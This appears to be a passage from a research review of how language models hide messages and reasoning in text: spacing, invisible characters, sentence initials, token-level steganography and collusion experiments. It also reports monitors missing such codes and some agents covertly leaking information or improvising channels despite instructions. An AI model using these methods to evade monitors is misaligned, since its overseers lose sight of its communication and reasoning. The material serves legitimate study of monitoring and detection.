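| What the file contains | What the screen shows | Characters | Bytes |
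|---|---|---|---|
| n, o, o, n | noon | 4 | 4 |
| n, o, zero-width space, o, n | noon | 5 | 7 |
| n, Cyrillic o, o, n | noon | 4 | 5 |

Careful reading doesn't help here because the three words look the same. A simple search for "noon" may find only the first.

A language model's tokenizer works on the stored bytes of a text, not on what the screen shows, so even a rare character becomes one or more tokens. The three versions of "noon" therefore reach the model as three different series of tokens. A model can also write such characters in text that looks clean on the reviewer's screen. The difference disappears if the model receives a screenshot, or if other software removes unusual characters before they reach the tokenizer. A model that receives the characters may still be unable to use them as a code, an ability Karpov tested for zero-width characters in *NEST*.

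Invisible characters and lookalike letters are easy to reveal once someone thinks to look for them. A log viewer can print a visible mark, or the character's number, wherever the text contains an invisible character. It can also highlight any letter that comes from a different alphabet than the rest of its word. Some code editors, including Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, already highlight both kinds. Deleting every invisible character instead would damage Persian text and break up some emoji. Standard Unicode normalisation merges many variant forms of the same character, but it leaves the zero-width space and the Cyrillic "o" unchanged.

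Highlighting also helps people catch errors that they can see but tend to miss. When Shafto printed the errors in bold italics, the share that people found and corrected rose from 59% to 83%.

### Reading the logs of AI agents

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), David Rein of the AI evaluation organisation METR argues that developers who regard an AI system as a possible adversary should treat its transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input. He therefore considers the software that records and displays them critical to security. For example, a viewer that displays text in the ordinary way leaves out any invisible characters the model wrote.

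Rein also notes that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. He cites an OpenAI report on an agent that found a way to reach an outside chatbot. An automated monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, so the person who began reviewing it three minutes later already knew where to look. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

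Some agent transcripts are too long for a person to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes transcripts that run to hundreds of pages, and one evaluation in which agents produced almost 13 million tokens. If that were ordinary English, at about three words for every four tokens, a person reading 255 words a minute would need more than 600 hours. The paper's software, also called Transect, puts events, sub-agent activity and labels written by a language model on one timeline, and lets a reviewer trace each label back to the original text. This makes review possible, but people then mostly read the passages that a model has labelled, and may never see a pattern of errors in the rest.

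A model has the clearest advantage over a human reviewer with invisible and look-alike characters, because the reviewer can't see the information they carry. A viewer that reveals these characters removes that advantage. With small, plausible errors, the advantage comes mainly from attention, since the model processes every token of a log that a person can only skim. A spelling checker makes up for much of this difference, but it can't help when the message lies in the choice between two correct words.

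## How much spelling, spacing and wording can carry

A pattern code can carry only as much information as the writer's free choices allow. Where any of *k* forms would be equally acceptable, choosing one carries log₂ *k* bits, so a choice between two forms carries one bit and a choice among four carries two. Bits from separate places add up because the numbers of possibilities multiply. Twenty places with two possible spacings each allow about a million patterns, so they carry at most 20 bits. That is enough to pick one entry from a list of a million, but only enough to spell out about four letters.

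The forms can also be whole sentences. In *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023), a chatbot opened its answer with one of 16 stock introductions, which carries four bits. In another scheme, the chatbot began by giving its age as a number from 0 to 63, which carries six bits.

### What it costs to look normal

These figures assume that the writer uses every form equally often, which real writers don't. Suppose someone normally types a double space after one word in twenty. A message made of random bits would double half the spaces, and anyone who counted them would notice. To keep to the writer's habits, the sender must leave most spaces single, and each place then carries less than a bit. The exact amount is the entropy of the choice. For two forms with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it is:

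H = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

This gives 1 bit per place when *p* is 0.5 but 0.29 bits when *p* is 0.05, so the twenty places carry fewer than 6 bits instead of 20.

The same formula gives how much information a code can carry through the choice of which words to misspell, if the text must keep its usual error rate.

| Usual share of misspelled words | Bits per word | Bits in 1,000 words |
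|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 469 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 81 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 | 1.5 |

A sender can hide a little more information by choosing how to misspell each word. If a word has eight equally common misspellings, the choice among them adds three bits. But a chatbot that rarely misspells words can hide almost nothing in its misspellings unless it makes more of them than usual.

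In September 2003, a member of a cryptography mailing list called hiding bits in scrambled inner letters a terrible idea, because the text would stand out. Honig (2003), in *Re: Simple inner transposition steganography*, replied that the sender need not make a mistake in every word and could imitate the errors people really make. That works, but it reduces capacity, and the table shows by how much.

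*New Designs for Improving the Efficiency and Resilience of Natural Language Watermarking* (Topkara, 2007) gives an example of a code that introduces frequent errors. A program hid 16 bits in three sentences, about 85 words long in total, by altering 18 words, mostly into misspellings such as "onlne" and "tpyos". A second version hid 16 bits in the same sentences by changing nine words into other real words, so that "typos" became "tyros" and "carried out" became "married out". A simple spelling checker would accept all nine, but a person reading for sense would notice several of them.

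### How much the choice of words can carry

Encoding a message in the choice between correct words leaves no errors to find, and it can carry far more data than deliberate errors can. At most steps, a language model assigns substantial probability to several next tokens. A program with access to those probabilities can use the secret message to choose which token to write.

*Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Jiang, 2026) describes a method of this kind in which each token appears as often as in the model's ordinary output. Apart from small rounding errors, this leaves no statistical trace for a reader without the secret key to find. With Meta's Llama-3.2-3B writing English, the method carried about 2.7 bits per token, so a 128-bit message would take about 48 tokens, or 36 words.

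*A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) shows that if the text must follow the model's normal distribution, such methods can't hide a message longer, on average, than the entropy of the text. Jiang's method used 88% of the available entropy in English. The receiver gets text, not tokens, so if the sender's program writes "week" and then "end", the receiver's software reads the single token "weekend" and can't recover the message. Jiang prevents this by using the shared key to decide in advance where such tokens end, which takes up most of the remaining entropy (7% to 9% of the total).

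Roger and Greenblatt measured an average entropy of 783 bits for whole answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. The answers were about 1,270 characters long, so this is roughly 600 bits per kilobyte. Newer models may offer less room for hidden messages because they are more certain of the next token, as *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) points out.

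A chatbot can't reach these upper limits just by writing. Jiang's method needs a program that controls token sampling and does exact arithmetic, and a receiver who runs the same model with the same key. In ordinary use, separate software samples the tokens, and the model can't carry out this procedure internally.

### When only some messages arrive

In practice, capacity also depends on how often the receiver decodes the message correctly. Roger and Greenblatt estimate it from two numbers, the length of the message in bits, *n*, and the frequency *f* with which the receiver recovers the whole message perfectly. They assume that a failure scrambles the message completely, so that every wrong result is equally likely. The capacity is then:

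C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The first term is the receiver's uncertainty before the text arrives, and the other two add up to the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The receiver doesn't know whether the decoded message is right or, if it is wrong, which of the 2ⁿ − 1 other messages is the true one.

Suppose a sender hides 30-bit messages and the receiver recovers one in ten:

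C = 30 − 0.1 × 3.32 − 0.9 × 30.15 ≈ 2.5 bits per answer

For long messages the result is close to *f* × *n*, which here would be 3 bits. The actual result is half a bit lower because the receiver doesn't know which answers decoded correctly.

The formula underestimates capacity because it treats a message with any wrong bits as a complete failure, even though a receiver who gets 29 of the 30 bits right has learned a great deal. Roger and Greenblatt also tried two other estimates. One treated each bit as a separate channel and was far too low for some schemes. The other also counted messages that were only a few bits off, and was somewhat too high. Their conclusions didn't depend on which estimate they used.

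Avoiding suspicion lowers capacity here too. One scheme put six-character codes into answers as made-up names, such as a town called "NNOLMH". The sender could look less suspicious by checking each answer and replacing the odd-looking ones with ordinary answers, but the replacements would carry no hidden message.

### Repairing errors and reading their pattern

Models read garbled text well, but correcting errors works against reading a message hidden in their pattern. The misspellings in "The trian to Leeds leaves at noon from platfrom four" encode the number 258, and those in "The train to Leeds laeves at noon form platform four" encode a different number. A reader who corrects either sentence gets the same train time and platform. Good correction gives the same result for every pattern of errors, so a high score on garbled messages is not evidence of skill with pattern codes.

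A model usually has to count words or characters to write a pattern code, and it has to find every error, with no false positives, to read one. Models are weak at some of this. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B could barely tell a misspelled word from an oddly split one.

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, give more direct evidence that models discard errors. They made images of 500 English pages of about 600 words each, scrambled the inner letters of about 7% of the words, and had AI models and older text-recognition programs copy out the text. The older programs never restored a scrambled word to its normal spelling. Such restorations made up 27% of the mistakes on scrambled words by Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and 59% of those by olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised in reading documents.

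These percentages are shares of the mistakes, and the models copied most scrambled words unchanged. Another Qwen model restored up to 10% of short scrambled words and none with eight letters or more, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash restored none. But even a low rate of repair is a serious problem for a pattern code, because if a reader corrects one error in ten, a message that depends on ten errors survives intact only about 35% of the time. Scrambling some words also led models to miscopy the undamaged words around them, up to seven times as often as on clean pages, and the recipient could mistake each of these slips for part of the code. Models that receive text directly, instead of as an image, may well do better.

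The corrections are also hard to predict, so a sender couldn't easily allow for the losses. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) tested similar models on historical documents from Uruguay and found that the models corrected some of the original spelling mistakes and kept others.

Models have trouble copying long, monotonous strings exactly, even when there are no errors to repair. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to make exact copies of strings made up of two symbols, such as 0 and 1. All three failed on a substantial share of the strings, and their accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50%. They were less accurate when the strings were more repetitive. The researchers think that a model finds its place by looking for an earlier stretch that resembles what it has just written, and a repetitive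 string contains many such stretches.

This matters for spacing codes, because a series of single and double spaces is a string made from two symbols. But Wen and colleagues used strings of at least 128 symbols and chose many of them for their repetitive structure, so a short code could be much easier. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) also gives anecdotal examples of leading chatbots in November 2025 miscounting the letters in altered words, such as "strawberry" with an extra R.

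A program can repair damaged text without losing the pattern of errors. It keeps the damaged version, has a model restore the original, and compares the two letter by letter to find the differences, which are the pattern. Zhou and Liao (2020), in *Information Hiding Based on Typing Errors*, presumably do something like this when they use the gap-filling model BERT to recover a message hidden in typing errors without having the original text. Without a program to do the comparison, a model could write out both versions and compare them itself, but a monitor could then read the comparison.

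### Five channels for sending a number

In *NEST*, Karpov tested how well models could write a given number through five different channels. Three of the channels used the first letters of words: the first word of each sentence, every word, or every other word. The fourth used single and double spaces between words, and the fifth used two kinds of zero-width character. A program then decoded the text and compared the result with the intended number:

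match ratio = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the number)

A ten-digit number with one wrong digit scores 0.9, and the score can't fall below 0. A model passed on a channel if its average score was at least 0.6, which is lenient because a number with four wrong digits out of ten is useless for most purposes. Karpov collected five answers per model for each of the letter channels and 25 for each of the other two.

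| Model | Sentence initials, no letter table | Sentence initials, with letter table | Word initials | Every other word | Spacing | Zero-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
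| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.35 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.00 | not run | not run | not run | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Sentence initials worked for every model except Claude Opus 4.7, which refused and returned empty answers, so its zeros don't measure its ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed only without the "letter table", a list in the instructions that assigned a letter to each digit. Four models passed on word initials, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 passed narrowly, which could be luck because each model gave only five answers. Only GPT-5.4 passed on every second word.

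Every model that tried spacing or zero-width characters failed by a wide margin. Ten random digits would score at least 0.1 on average, because about one would be right by chance. No model reached that score, so most of the answers can't have decoded to anything like a ten-digit number, and the failures were probably more than a few misplaced spaces.

Models were best at handling messages hidden in the first letters of sentences, even though that channel needed the most text for the same message. A ten-digit number contains about 33 bits. Karpov's spacing code wrote each digit as four bits, so the number needed 40 gaps between words, which two or three sentences can supply. Using the first letters of words took only ten words, while using the first letters of sentences took ten sentences.

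Sentence initials are probably easier for models to encode because they restrict only the first word of each sentence. Word initials restrict every word, and the text still has to make sense. A spacing code doesn't restrict the words, but the model must keep track of its position through 40 nearly identical gaps. Tokenization may make spacing harder still. As Jiang notes, most word tokens in Llama's vocabulary already begin with a space, so a double space requires a token that is rare in ordinary prose. No one has tested which of these reasons matters most.

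These results support only part of the argument about repair and pattern. A program did all the decoding, so the test measured only how well models write such codes, not how well they read them. The three channels based on letters also leave every word spelled normally. The two channels that alter the surface of the text were the only two that failed. Karpov didn't test a code made of misspellings, which would require the model to choose the right words to misspell and keep count of them.

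### What the test leaves open

The models had to produce the hidden number directly in their prose. Many AI agents can also write and run code, and a few lines of code can place 40 double spaces and read them back without error. For these agents, only the arithmetic limits how much spacing can carry, and their weakness at counting hardly matters. But they would usually leave the program, or the command that ran it, in their logs, where a monitor could find it.

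Karpov also switched off the models' separate reasoning where possible, so they couldn't draft a text, count the gaps and correct it before answering. A model that can do this privately might score much better, particularly on spacing.

All the models also worked from instructions alone. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, might teach a model to use a channel that it can't use from a description. Failure under instructions is weak evidence against that, because ordinary training includes very little text with messages hidden in its spacing.

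The newest models in the test were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused to take part. The table gives little reason to expect newer models to fail too, since GPT-5.4 already scored almost perfectly on word initials, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which is smaller and older, scored 0.14. Karpov also chose all five channels himself, and a model free to devise its own might pick one that suits it better, such as the order of items in a list.

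## Passing messages from one model to another

One model can pass a hidden message to another only if four conditions hold: both models use the same scheme, the sender works the message into text that still reads naturally, the receiver extracts it, and the monitor doesn't notice. The probabilities multiply, so if each condition holds 80% of the time, the exchange succeeds only about 41% of the time. Experiments differ in which conditions they test and in how much the researchers arranged beforehand, so their success rates are hard to compare.

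### What the two sides must share

In the simplest kind of hiding, the sender alters an ordinary text. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) says both sides must then know which features of the text carry the message, how to turn a message into those features, and how to turn the features back into a message. Ideally each side also knows that the other knows this, though a good guess may be enough in practice. Schemes that leave no statistical trace, like Jiang's, also require matching settings for picking tokens and usually a shared secret key.

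Motwani and colleagues also explain why agents might hide their cooperation even if nobody trained them to deceive. Suppose training rewards an agent for *J* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is its success at the main task and *h* is its record of following the rules. Colluding to break the rules raises *g*, whether openly or secretly. The overseer punishes open collusion, which lowers *h*, but secret collusion leaves *h* unchanged. Secret collusion therefore gives a higher *J* than honest work or open collusion.

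This argument assumes that the overseer never detects the hidden messages. If collusion gains the agents *G*, and the overseer catches them with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *P*, secret collusion benefits them on average only when *G* is greater than *qP*. Agents that hide messages badly therefore have less reason to collude, unless the penalty is small.

### Experiments in 2024 and 2025

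Motwani and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In the group test, one model had to pass a secret to another in ordinary-looking text while an overseer model read their messages. GPT-4 succeeded about 26% of the time, far better than the older models. It also encoded and decoded Base64 correctly in 92% of trials, and a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, in 54%. It couldn't carry out modern encryption without a software tool. The researchers concluded that ordinary monitoring was probably enough for the models of the time, but that GPT-4's jump in ability made repeated testing necessary.

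In *NEST*, Karpov summarises two later studies. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024), Mathew, Matthews and colleagues examined how secret collusion emerges and how to prevent it. When OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 colluded, it mostly used coded hints, which need no prior agreement because both sides already understand the language. When the researchers told models to hide messages, the messages carried up to about 4.6 bits, enough to pick one of 24 options.

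The other study, *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025), is by Karpov and three colleagues. Its models, some instructed and others fine-tuned, passed up to 32 bits, slightly less information than a ten-digit number holds. But the two sides had to agree on the scheme in advance. The researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning would lead a code to emerge by itself in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but none emerged.

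Motwani and colleagues had more success with training. According to Karpov, they obtained new encoding schemes by combining training on examples with a simplified form of reinforcement learning. The examples may have made the difference, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a code that already works occasionally, and two models that start with no code may never find one that both understand.

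### Hiding a count in the first letters of sentences

The largest test of the sender's skill is the counting task in *NEST*. Karpov gave 34 models the scheme, the message and a table that assigned a letter to each digit and was reshuffled for every trial. The model had to answer an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, in sentences whose first letters encoded a series of evenly spaced numbers. The series 12, 15, 18, 21 has eight digits, so it takes eight sentences.

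The models came from six families (Claude, GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen) and completed more than 10,000 trials, with series of 4 to 50 digits. Karpov switched off their separate reasoning where he could. A program again did the decoding. He measured the share of digits that were correct and the share of trials in which the whole series was correct.

| Digits | Claude Opus 4.5: numbers right | Whole series right | Grok Code Fast: numbers right | Whole series right | Claude Opus 4.1: numbers right | Whole series right |
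|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 54% | 76% | 37% | 75% | 24% |
| 8 | 79% | 54% | 65% | 23% | 65% | 35% |
| 16 | 29% | 0% | 36% | 4% | 24% | 0% |
| 26 | 19% | 0% | 20% | 1% | 18% | 0% |

These three were among the best models, but many others scored near zero at every length. Luck can't explain the good results, since ordinary English sentences would match each digit about 6% of the time and a whole four-digit series about once in 100,000 trials. Accuracy fell sharply after eight digits. Claude Opus 4.5 got 46% of the numbers right at ten digits and 12% at fifty.

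At four digits, Claude Opus 4.5 got nearly all the numbers right but only about half of the series. One wrong number in a series of at most four would lower the share of correct numbers in that series by at least 25 percentage points, so wrong numbers alone can hardly explain the gap. Some of the failed answers probably contained all the right letters followed by an extra sentence. A real receiver would have trouble with these answers too, because it couldn't identify where the message ended.

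Series of single digits were much easier. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 77% of the four-digit series and all of the eight-digit series perfectly, and several other models got more than half of the eight-digit series right. Karpov concludes that the main difficulty is splitting longer numbers into digits and placing them in order.

However, the perfect score gives little idea of how much information the model could pass to another model. Eight single digits that rise in equal steps can only be 0 to 7, 1 to 8 or 2 to 9, so a receiver who knew the format would learn only which of the three series it was, or about 1.6 bits. The model had to look up a letter for each digit and start a sensible sentence with it, but each digit followed from the one before. The counting task therefore measures how well a model can place letters. GPT-5.4's perfect score on ten-digit numbers in Karpov's comparison of channels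 suggests that newer models can do more.

Within a model family, later models usually did better. Averaged over all lengths, Claude Opus 4 got 43% of the numbers right, Opus 4.1 got 45% and Opus 4.5 got 55%, while Claude Haiku 3 got 9% and Haiku 4.5 got 20%. OpenAI's models were an exception, with GPT-4.1 reaching 31%, ahead of both the older GPT-4 models and the newer GPT-5 series.

The GPT-5 models refused more often, which lowered their scores but is little evidence of what they could do. GPT-5.2 refused in about half of its trials. In six of 644 trials, it wrote that it couldn't help with hidden encoding and then encoded part of the series anyway.

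### How rarely the monitor noticed

The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the everyday question and each answer, but not the other model's instructions. Karpov tested it on answers from three leading models, excluding those in which the model openly worked on the series. The monitor missed at least 88% of the answers in every group. It caught about 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers with single-digit series, even though 97% of the numbers were right.

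The monitor's instructions listed patterns in the first letters of words or sentences among the signs of a hidden message, although Karpov writes that the monitor had no hint of the method. The monitor still missed the messages. The shuffled table probably explains this, because the initials D, M, T, P, C, R, F and B don't spell anything.

Counting the first letters of sentences might have worked better. Every encoded sentence began with one of the same ten letters, which begin about 55% to 60% of English words. Eight ordinary sentences in a row would all start with one of these letters only about 1% of the time. One such answer could be a coincidence, but if someone had thought to check first letters, a program that tallied them over a few dozen answers would have found the pattern.

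### Whether the writer or the reader fails

When a message doesn't arrive, either the sender failed to write it or the receiver failed to read it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, distinguished these failures by having a program check whether the message could be reconstructed from the text. They collected 7,200 texts in which Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash hid short phrases, such as "media molds us", in answers to ordinary requests. Each model then tried to decode its own texts. The researchers gave the sender and receiver the same rule, one of six, so part of the scheme was settled in advance.

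Gemini recovered 89% of its messages, Claude 59% and GPT 53%. These figures don't measure how well the messages were hidden. Some of the texts, for example, contained plain Base64 strings, which a monitor would see at once.

Of the 2,379 messages that didn't arrive, the program found 168 intact in the text, so the reader caused at least 7% of the failures. The true share may be higher, because the program recognised only certain patterns and couldn't account for 946 of the messages that did arrive. The writer clearly caused many failures. One rule placed the hidden letters at the start of every other sentence, and 337 of GPT-5.4-mini's 400 answers under that rule were too short to hold the message.

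Several rules left the models to work out a step themselves. The binary rule, for instance, turned the phrase into zeros and ones but didn't specify how they should appear in the answer. Gemini often encoded them in word lengths, using even lengths for one digit and odd lengths for the other. Overall, 28% of Gemini's texts contained a pattern of this kind that no instruction mentioned, compared with 1% of Claude's and 0.3% of GPT's. Tailor and colleagues found some of these patterns only by studying the texts afterwards, so coincidence is a concern, but they found no matches when they ran the same checks on 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages.

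They then gave all three models the same texts to decode. Gemini had written nearly all of the texts that used word lengths.

| How the text carries the message | Texts | Gemini decoded | GPT decoded | Claude decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd and even word lengths | 158 | 157 | 19 | 1 |
| First letters, sorted by half of the alphabet | 162 | 158 | 1 | 1 |
| A visible Base64 string | 87 | 87 | 87 | 86 |

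The other models had no trouble decoding Base64, so they must have failed to find the code in the prose. On a sample of 72 texts with unmentioned patterns, telling the models where to look raised Claude's successes from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. When given the extracted symbols, GPT decoded all 72 and Claude decoded 56.

In a separate test of messages encoded in word lengths, the researchers explained the method and marked where the message began and ended, but Claude and GPT still failed to extract the correct symbols from any of the 12 texts. This is consistent with the models' weakness at counting, which probably also makes spacing codes harder for them.

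### Readers that repair the hidden message

A receiving model's repairs can help it recover a hidden message, but they can also change the message. Tailor and colleagues altered texts that Gemini had decoded correctly so that the hidden phrase differed by one character. Gemini still returned the old phrase in 44 of 58 cases and returned the new one in only four. When they replaced the whole hidden phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

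Gemini evidently read the hidden letters, because it couldn't have followed the full replacements otherwise. It probably also corrected them towards likely English, as models do with misspelled text. When the hidden phrase became "meeia molds us", Gemini returned "media molds us". But it followed a change from "virtual care here" to "virtual case here", where both versions are real words.

The same habit would explain why readers often recovered the message even when the writer had made mistakes. Under the two rules based on the first letters of sentences, the models recovered 294 messages in which at least one letter was missing or in the wrong place. Gemini recovered 56 of the 62 messages it had misplaced under the every-other-sentence rule.

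Hidden phrases in plain English are therefore more robust than the sender's accuracy suggests. The receiver would not be able to correct a password, an account number or an unfamiliar name in the same way, because a wrong character would not stand out. It might even change a correct but unusual string into a familiar word.

### Agreeing on a scheme without discussing it

Two models that have never exchanged a message can share a scheme only if both arrive at it independently. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described how people do this by looking for an option that stands out and expecting others to choose it too. Such an option is now called a Schelling point.

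Motwani and colleagues tested whether two copies of GPT-4 could agree on a scheme for encoding and decoding messages. The copies picked the same whole number about half the time. They agreed on a simple scheme in about 56% of trials, on a complex one in 16%, and on one written as computer code in 22%. Agreement was common only for simple schemes, which are also the easiest for a monitor to guess.

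Gemini's use of word lengths is newer evidence of the same ability. As a reader, Gemini was told about the binary rule but not about word lengths, yet it decoded nearly every text that used them. All three models had the same instructions, so the only other thing Gemini the writer and Gemini the reader shared was their training. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents sometimes coordinated fully without prior communication or tools.

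Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026), in *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 to hide each of 50 short messages in a picture, without suggesting how. Fable draws by writing SVG, a text format that describes each shape by numbers for its position, size and colour. In 33 of the 50 pictures, it drew a row of similar objects whose heights stood for letters, with taller objects for letters later in the alphabet. In 23 of these, the objects were buildings in a night skyline.

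The researchers showed a screenshot of each picture to Fable in a new session and asked whether it contained a message and, if so, what it was. This fresh copy had no access to the SVG file and knew of no agreed scheme. Kezin and colleagues sort the schemes into five families and show one picture from each. The fresh copy decoded four of these five pictures, but not the one that hid its message in colours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra decoded 44 of Fable's 50 pictures, according to Loupia (2026) in *Une IA d’Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles*, an article on the French technology site Clubic.

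GPT-6 Astra's success shows that the scheme wasn't private to Fable. If a receiver can guess a convention without a key, a monitor can too, so an unplanned code is safe only from monitors that are less capable or don't look for it. The researchers had asked the readers in this test about a hidden message, whereas a monitor that reads thousands of ordinary outputs first has to pick out the ones that might contain a message.

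### From pictures to text

The picture test is evidence that copies of a model would tend to choose the same scheme for text if given a free choice. It is much weaker evidence of how well they could carry out a scheme in prose. In one of Fable's pictures, the heights of the stars above a mountain lake spell "The monster acts on the moonshine module". The 34 letters would amount to about 160 bits if all letters were equally likely. Spelling them out in the first letters of sentences would take 34 sentences, well beyond the length at which the models in *NEST* failed.

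Hiding a message is easier in a picture than in text because Fable could place each star at any height without making the drawing look worse, whereas every word in a text has to fit the grammar and the subject. Fable also worked at its highest reasoning setting, so unlike Karpov's models, it could plan the whole picture first. No one has run the counting task on Fable with reasoning switched on, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from planning.

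### Hiding on instruction and hiding unprompted

In most of these experiments, a person told the model to hide something. Fable chose its own scheme and Gemini filled in a missing part of one, but neither decided by itself to send a secret message. The results show what models can do on request, but not how often a model would try it unasked.

There is some evidence that models communicate covertly without being asked to. In a case study by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 passed on confidential information against its instructions when it and the user both knew something that an overseer seemed not to know. They regard this as collusion without an explicit prompt, although they had supplied the secret, the overseer and the shared knowledge. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that leading agents improvised covert channels while carrying out tasks, despite their instructions. This result is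 more relevant to deployed agents than tests in which researchers ask for a hidden message.

Karpov cites Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, as documenting attempts by AI systems outside the laboratory to communicate through steganography. Judging who began such an exchange requires the whole conversation, because chatbots readily continue a story that a user has started. If the user asked for a secret language, or cast the chatbot as a being that longs to reach others of its kind, strange symbols fit the story. A person who copied the text from one chatbot to the other also chose what to pass on.

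An exchange of meaningless text is also easy to mistake for communication. A chatbot that receives a row of symbols may reply as if it had understood, and the first chatbot may accept the reply. A better test is to give the text to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation and compare its reading with what the sender was supposed to convey. The content has to be something the reader couldn't guess, since Gemini's corrections show how easily a model can supply a likely phrase.

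Agents that work for companies leave logs, which makes their exchanges easier to check than those of chatbots on social media. Rein observes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning, which suggests that the agents involved made little use of hidden messages. But this covers only the incidents that people discovered, and they would be least likely to discover a well-hidden exchange.

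## Reasoning through encoded text

Encoded reasoning is harder than sending a hidden message because the model has to work out each step before hiding it. Suppose a model secretly adds a list of numbers while answering a question about coffee, and records each running total in the first letters of its sentences. For each total, it has to do the addition, convert the digits to letters, and write sensible sentences about coffee that begin with those letters. Then it has to read the total back from its own text before adding the next number.

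Mistakes also do more damage in encoded reasoning than in a message. Gemini could recover the intended phrase from "meeia molds us", but a running total with one wrong digit looks as plausible as the right one and makes every later total wrong.

Encoded reasoning has some advantages over hidden messages. The same model writes and reads the text, so two parties don't have to agree on a scheme. An intermediate result can also be small. Specifying one of 18 possible values takes only about 4.2 bits, which a single choice of sentence can carry.

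### One of eighteen opening sentences

In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt used such a choice of sentence to show that a model can learn to hide a step of its reasoning. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer political questions in line with the user's views. The user revealed those views only indirectly, by giving a birth year, an age, and an opinion of the president elected when they were that age. For example, someone born in 1950 who disliked the president elected when they were 22 disliked Richard Nixon, the Republican who won in 1972, and is probably liberal.

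This takes several steps, and GPT-3.5 could not do them all at once. Even after training on 2,000 examples of direct answers, it couldn't work out which side the user was on. Another copy learned to begin its answer with one of 18 stock sentences, one for each US presidential election from 1952 to 2020. The sentence for 1972 was "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand". This copy agreed with the user more often. It could work out the election year, record it by choosing the matching sentence, and then use that sentence to choose the liberal or conservative answer.

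An opening sentence also gives a model more tokens, and therefore more computation, before it answers. To test whether this explained the gain, Roger and Greenblatt trained a control model to open with one of the same 18 sentences, chosen at random. It did no better than the model that answered directly, so the improvement came from the match between the sentence and the year.

The researchers repeated the training with the code six times. In two runs, the model didn't learn to use the code accurately, so 2,000 worked examples were not always enough to teach it. The average over all six was still higher than for direct answers or random openings, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 3% of the time.

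This was a favourable case for encoded reasoning. Roger and Greenblatt invented the code and taught it to the model by example. The model had to hide only one result, always in the same place, and it used a ready-made sentence instead of writing its own cover text.

### Hidden problems behind everyday questions

In the reasoning experiment in *NEST*, Karpov gave models much less help, supplying instructions but no training or stock sentences. Each model had to answer a cover question in natural prose while encoding its reasoning about a hidden problem in the first letters of its sentences. It then gave its answer to the hidden problem on a marked line at the end, which software removed before the monitor read the text.

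The hidden problems were multi-step arithmetic, long sums, linear equations and mazes, all from a puzzle generator called Reasoning Gym. Encoded reasoning can help only if a problem is too hard for the model to answer directly but easy enough to solve in writing. Karpov therefore adjusted the difficulty for each model and type of problem, looking for a level at which the model solved about 90% of the problems with ordinary written reasoning and about 30% without it. From 100 problems at that level, he kept those the model had solved only with written reasoning.

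Stronger models needed harder problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to add 12 numbers of two or three digits, while Claude Opus 4.6 had to add 25 numbers of three or four digits. No maze met the requirements for Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. That left 18 combinations of model and problem type, with 50 attempts at each.

Karpov compared the encoded answers with four baselines. The model answered directly, reasoned openly, wrote 400 dots before answering, or solved both tasks without hiding anything. An encoded answer counted as a success only if it met four conditions:

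1. The hidden answer was correct.
2. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, noticed neither open reasoning about the hidden problem nor a code.
3. The model got the same problem wrong when it answered directly.
4. The model got the same problem wrong after writing the dots.

The last two conditions exclude problems that the model could have solved without using anything it had encoded. Open reasoning served only to show that the model could solve the problem.

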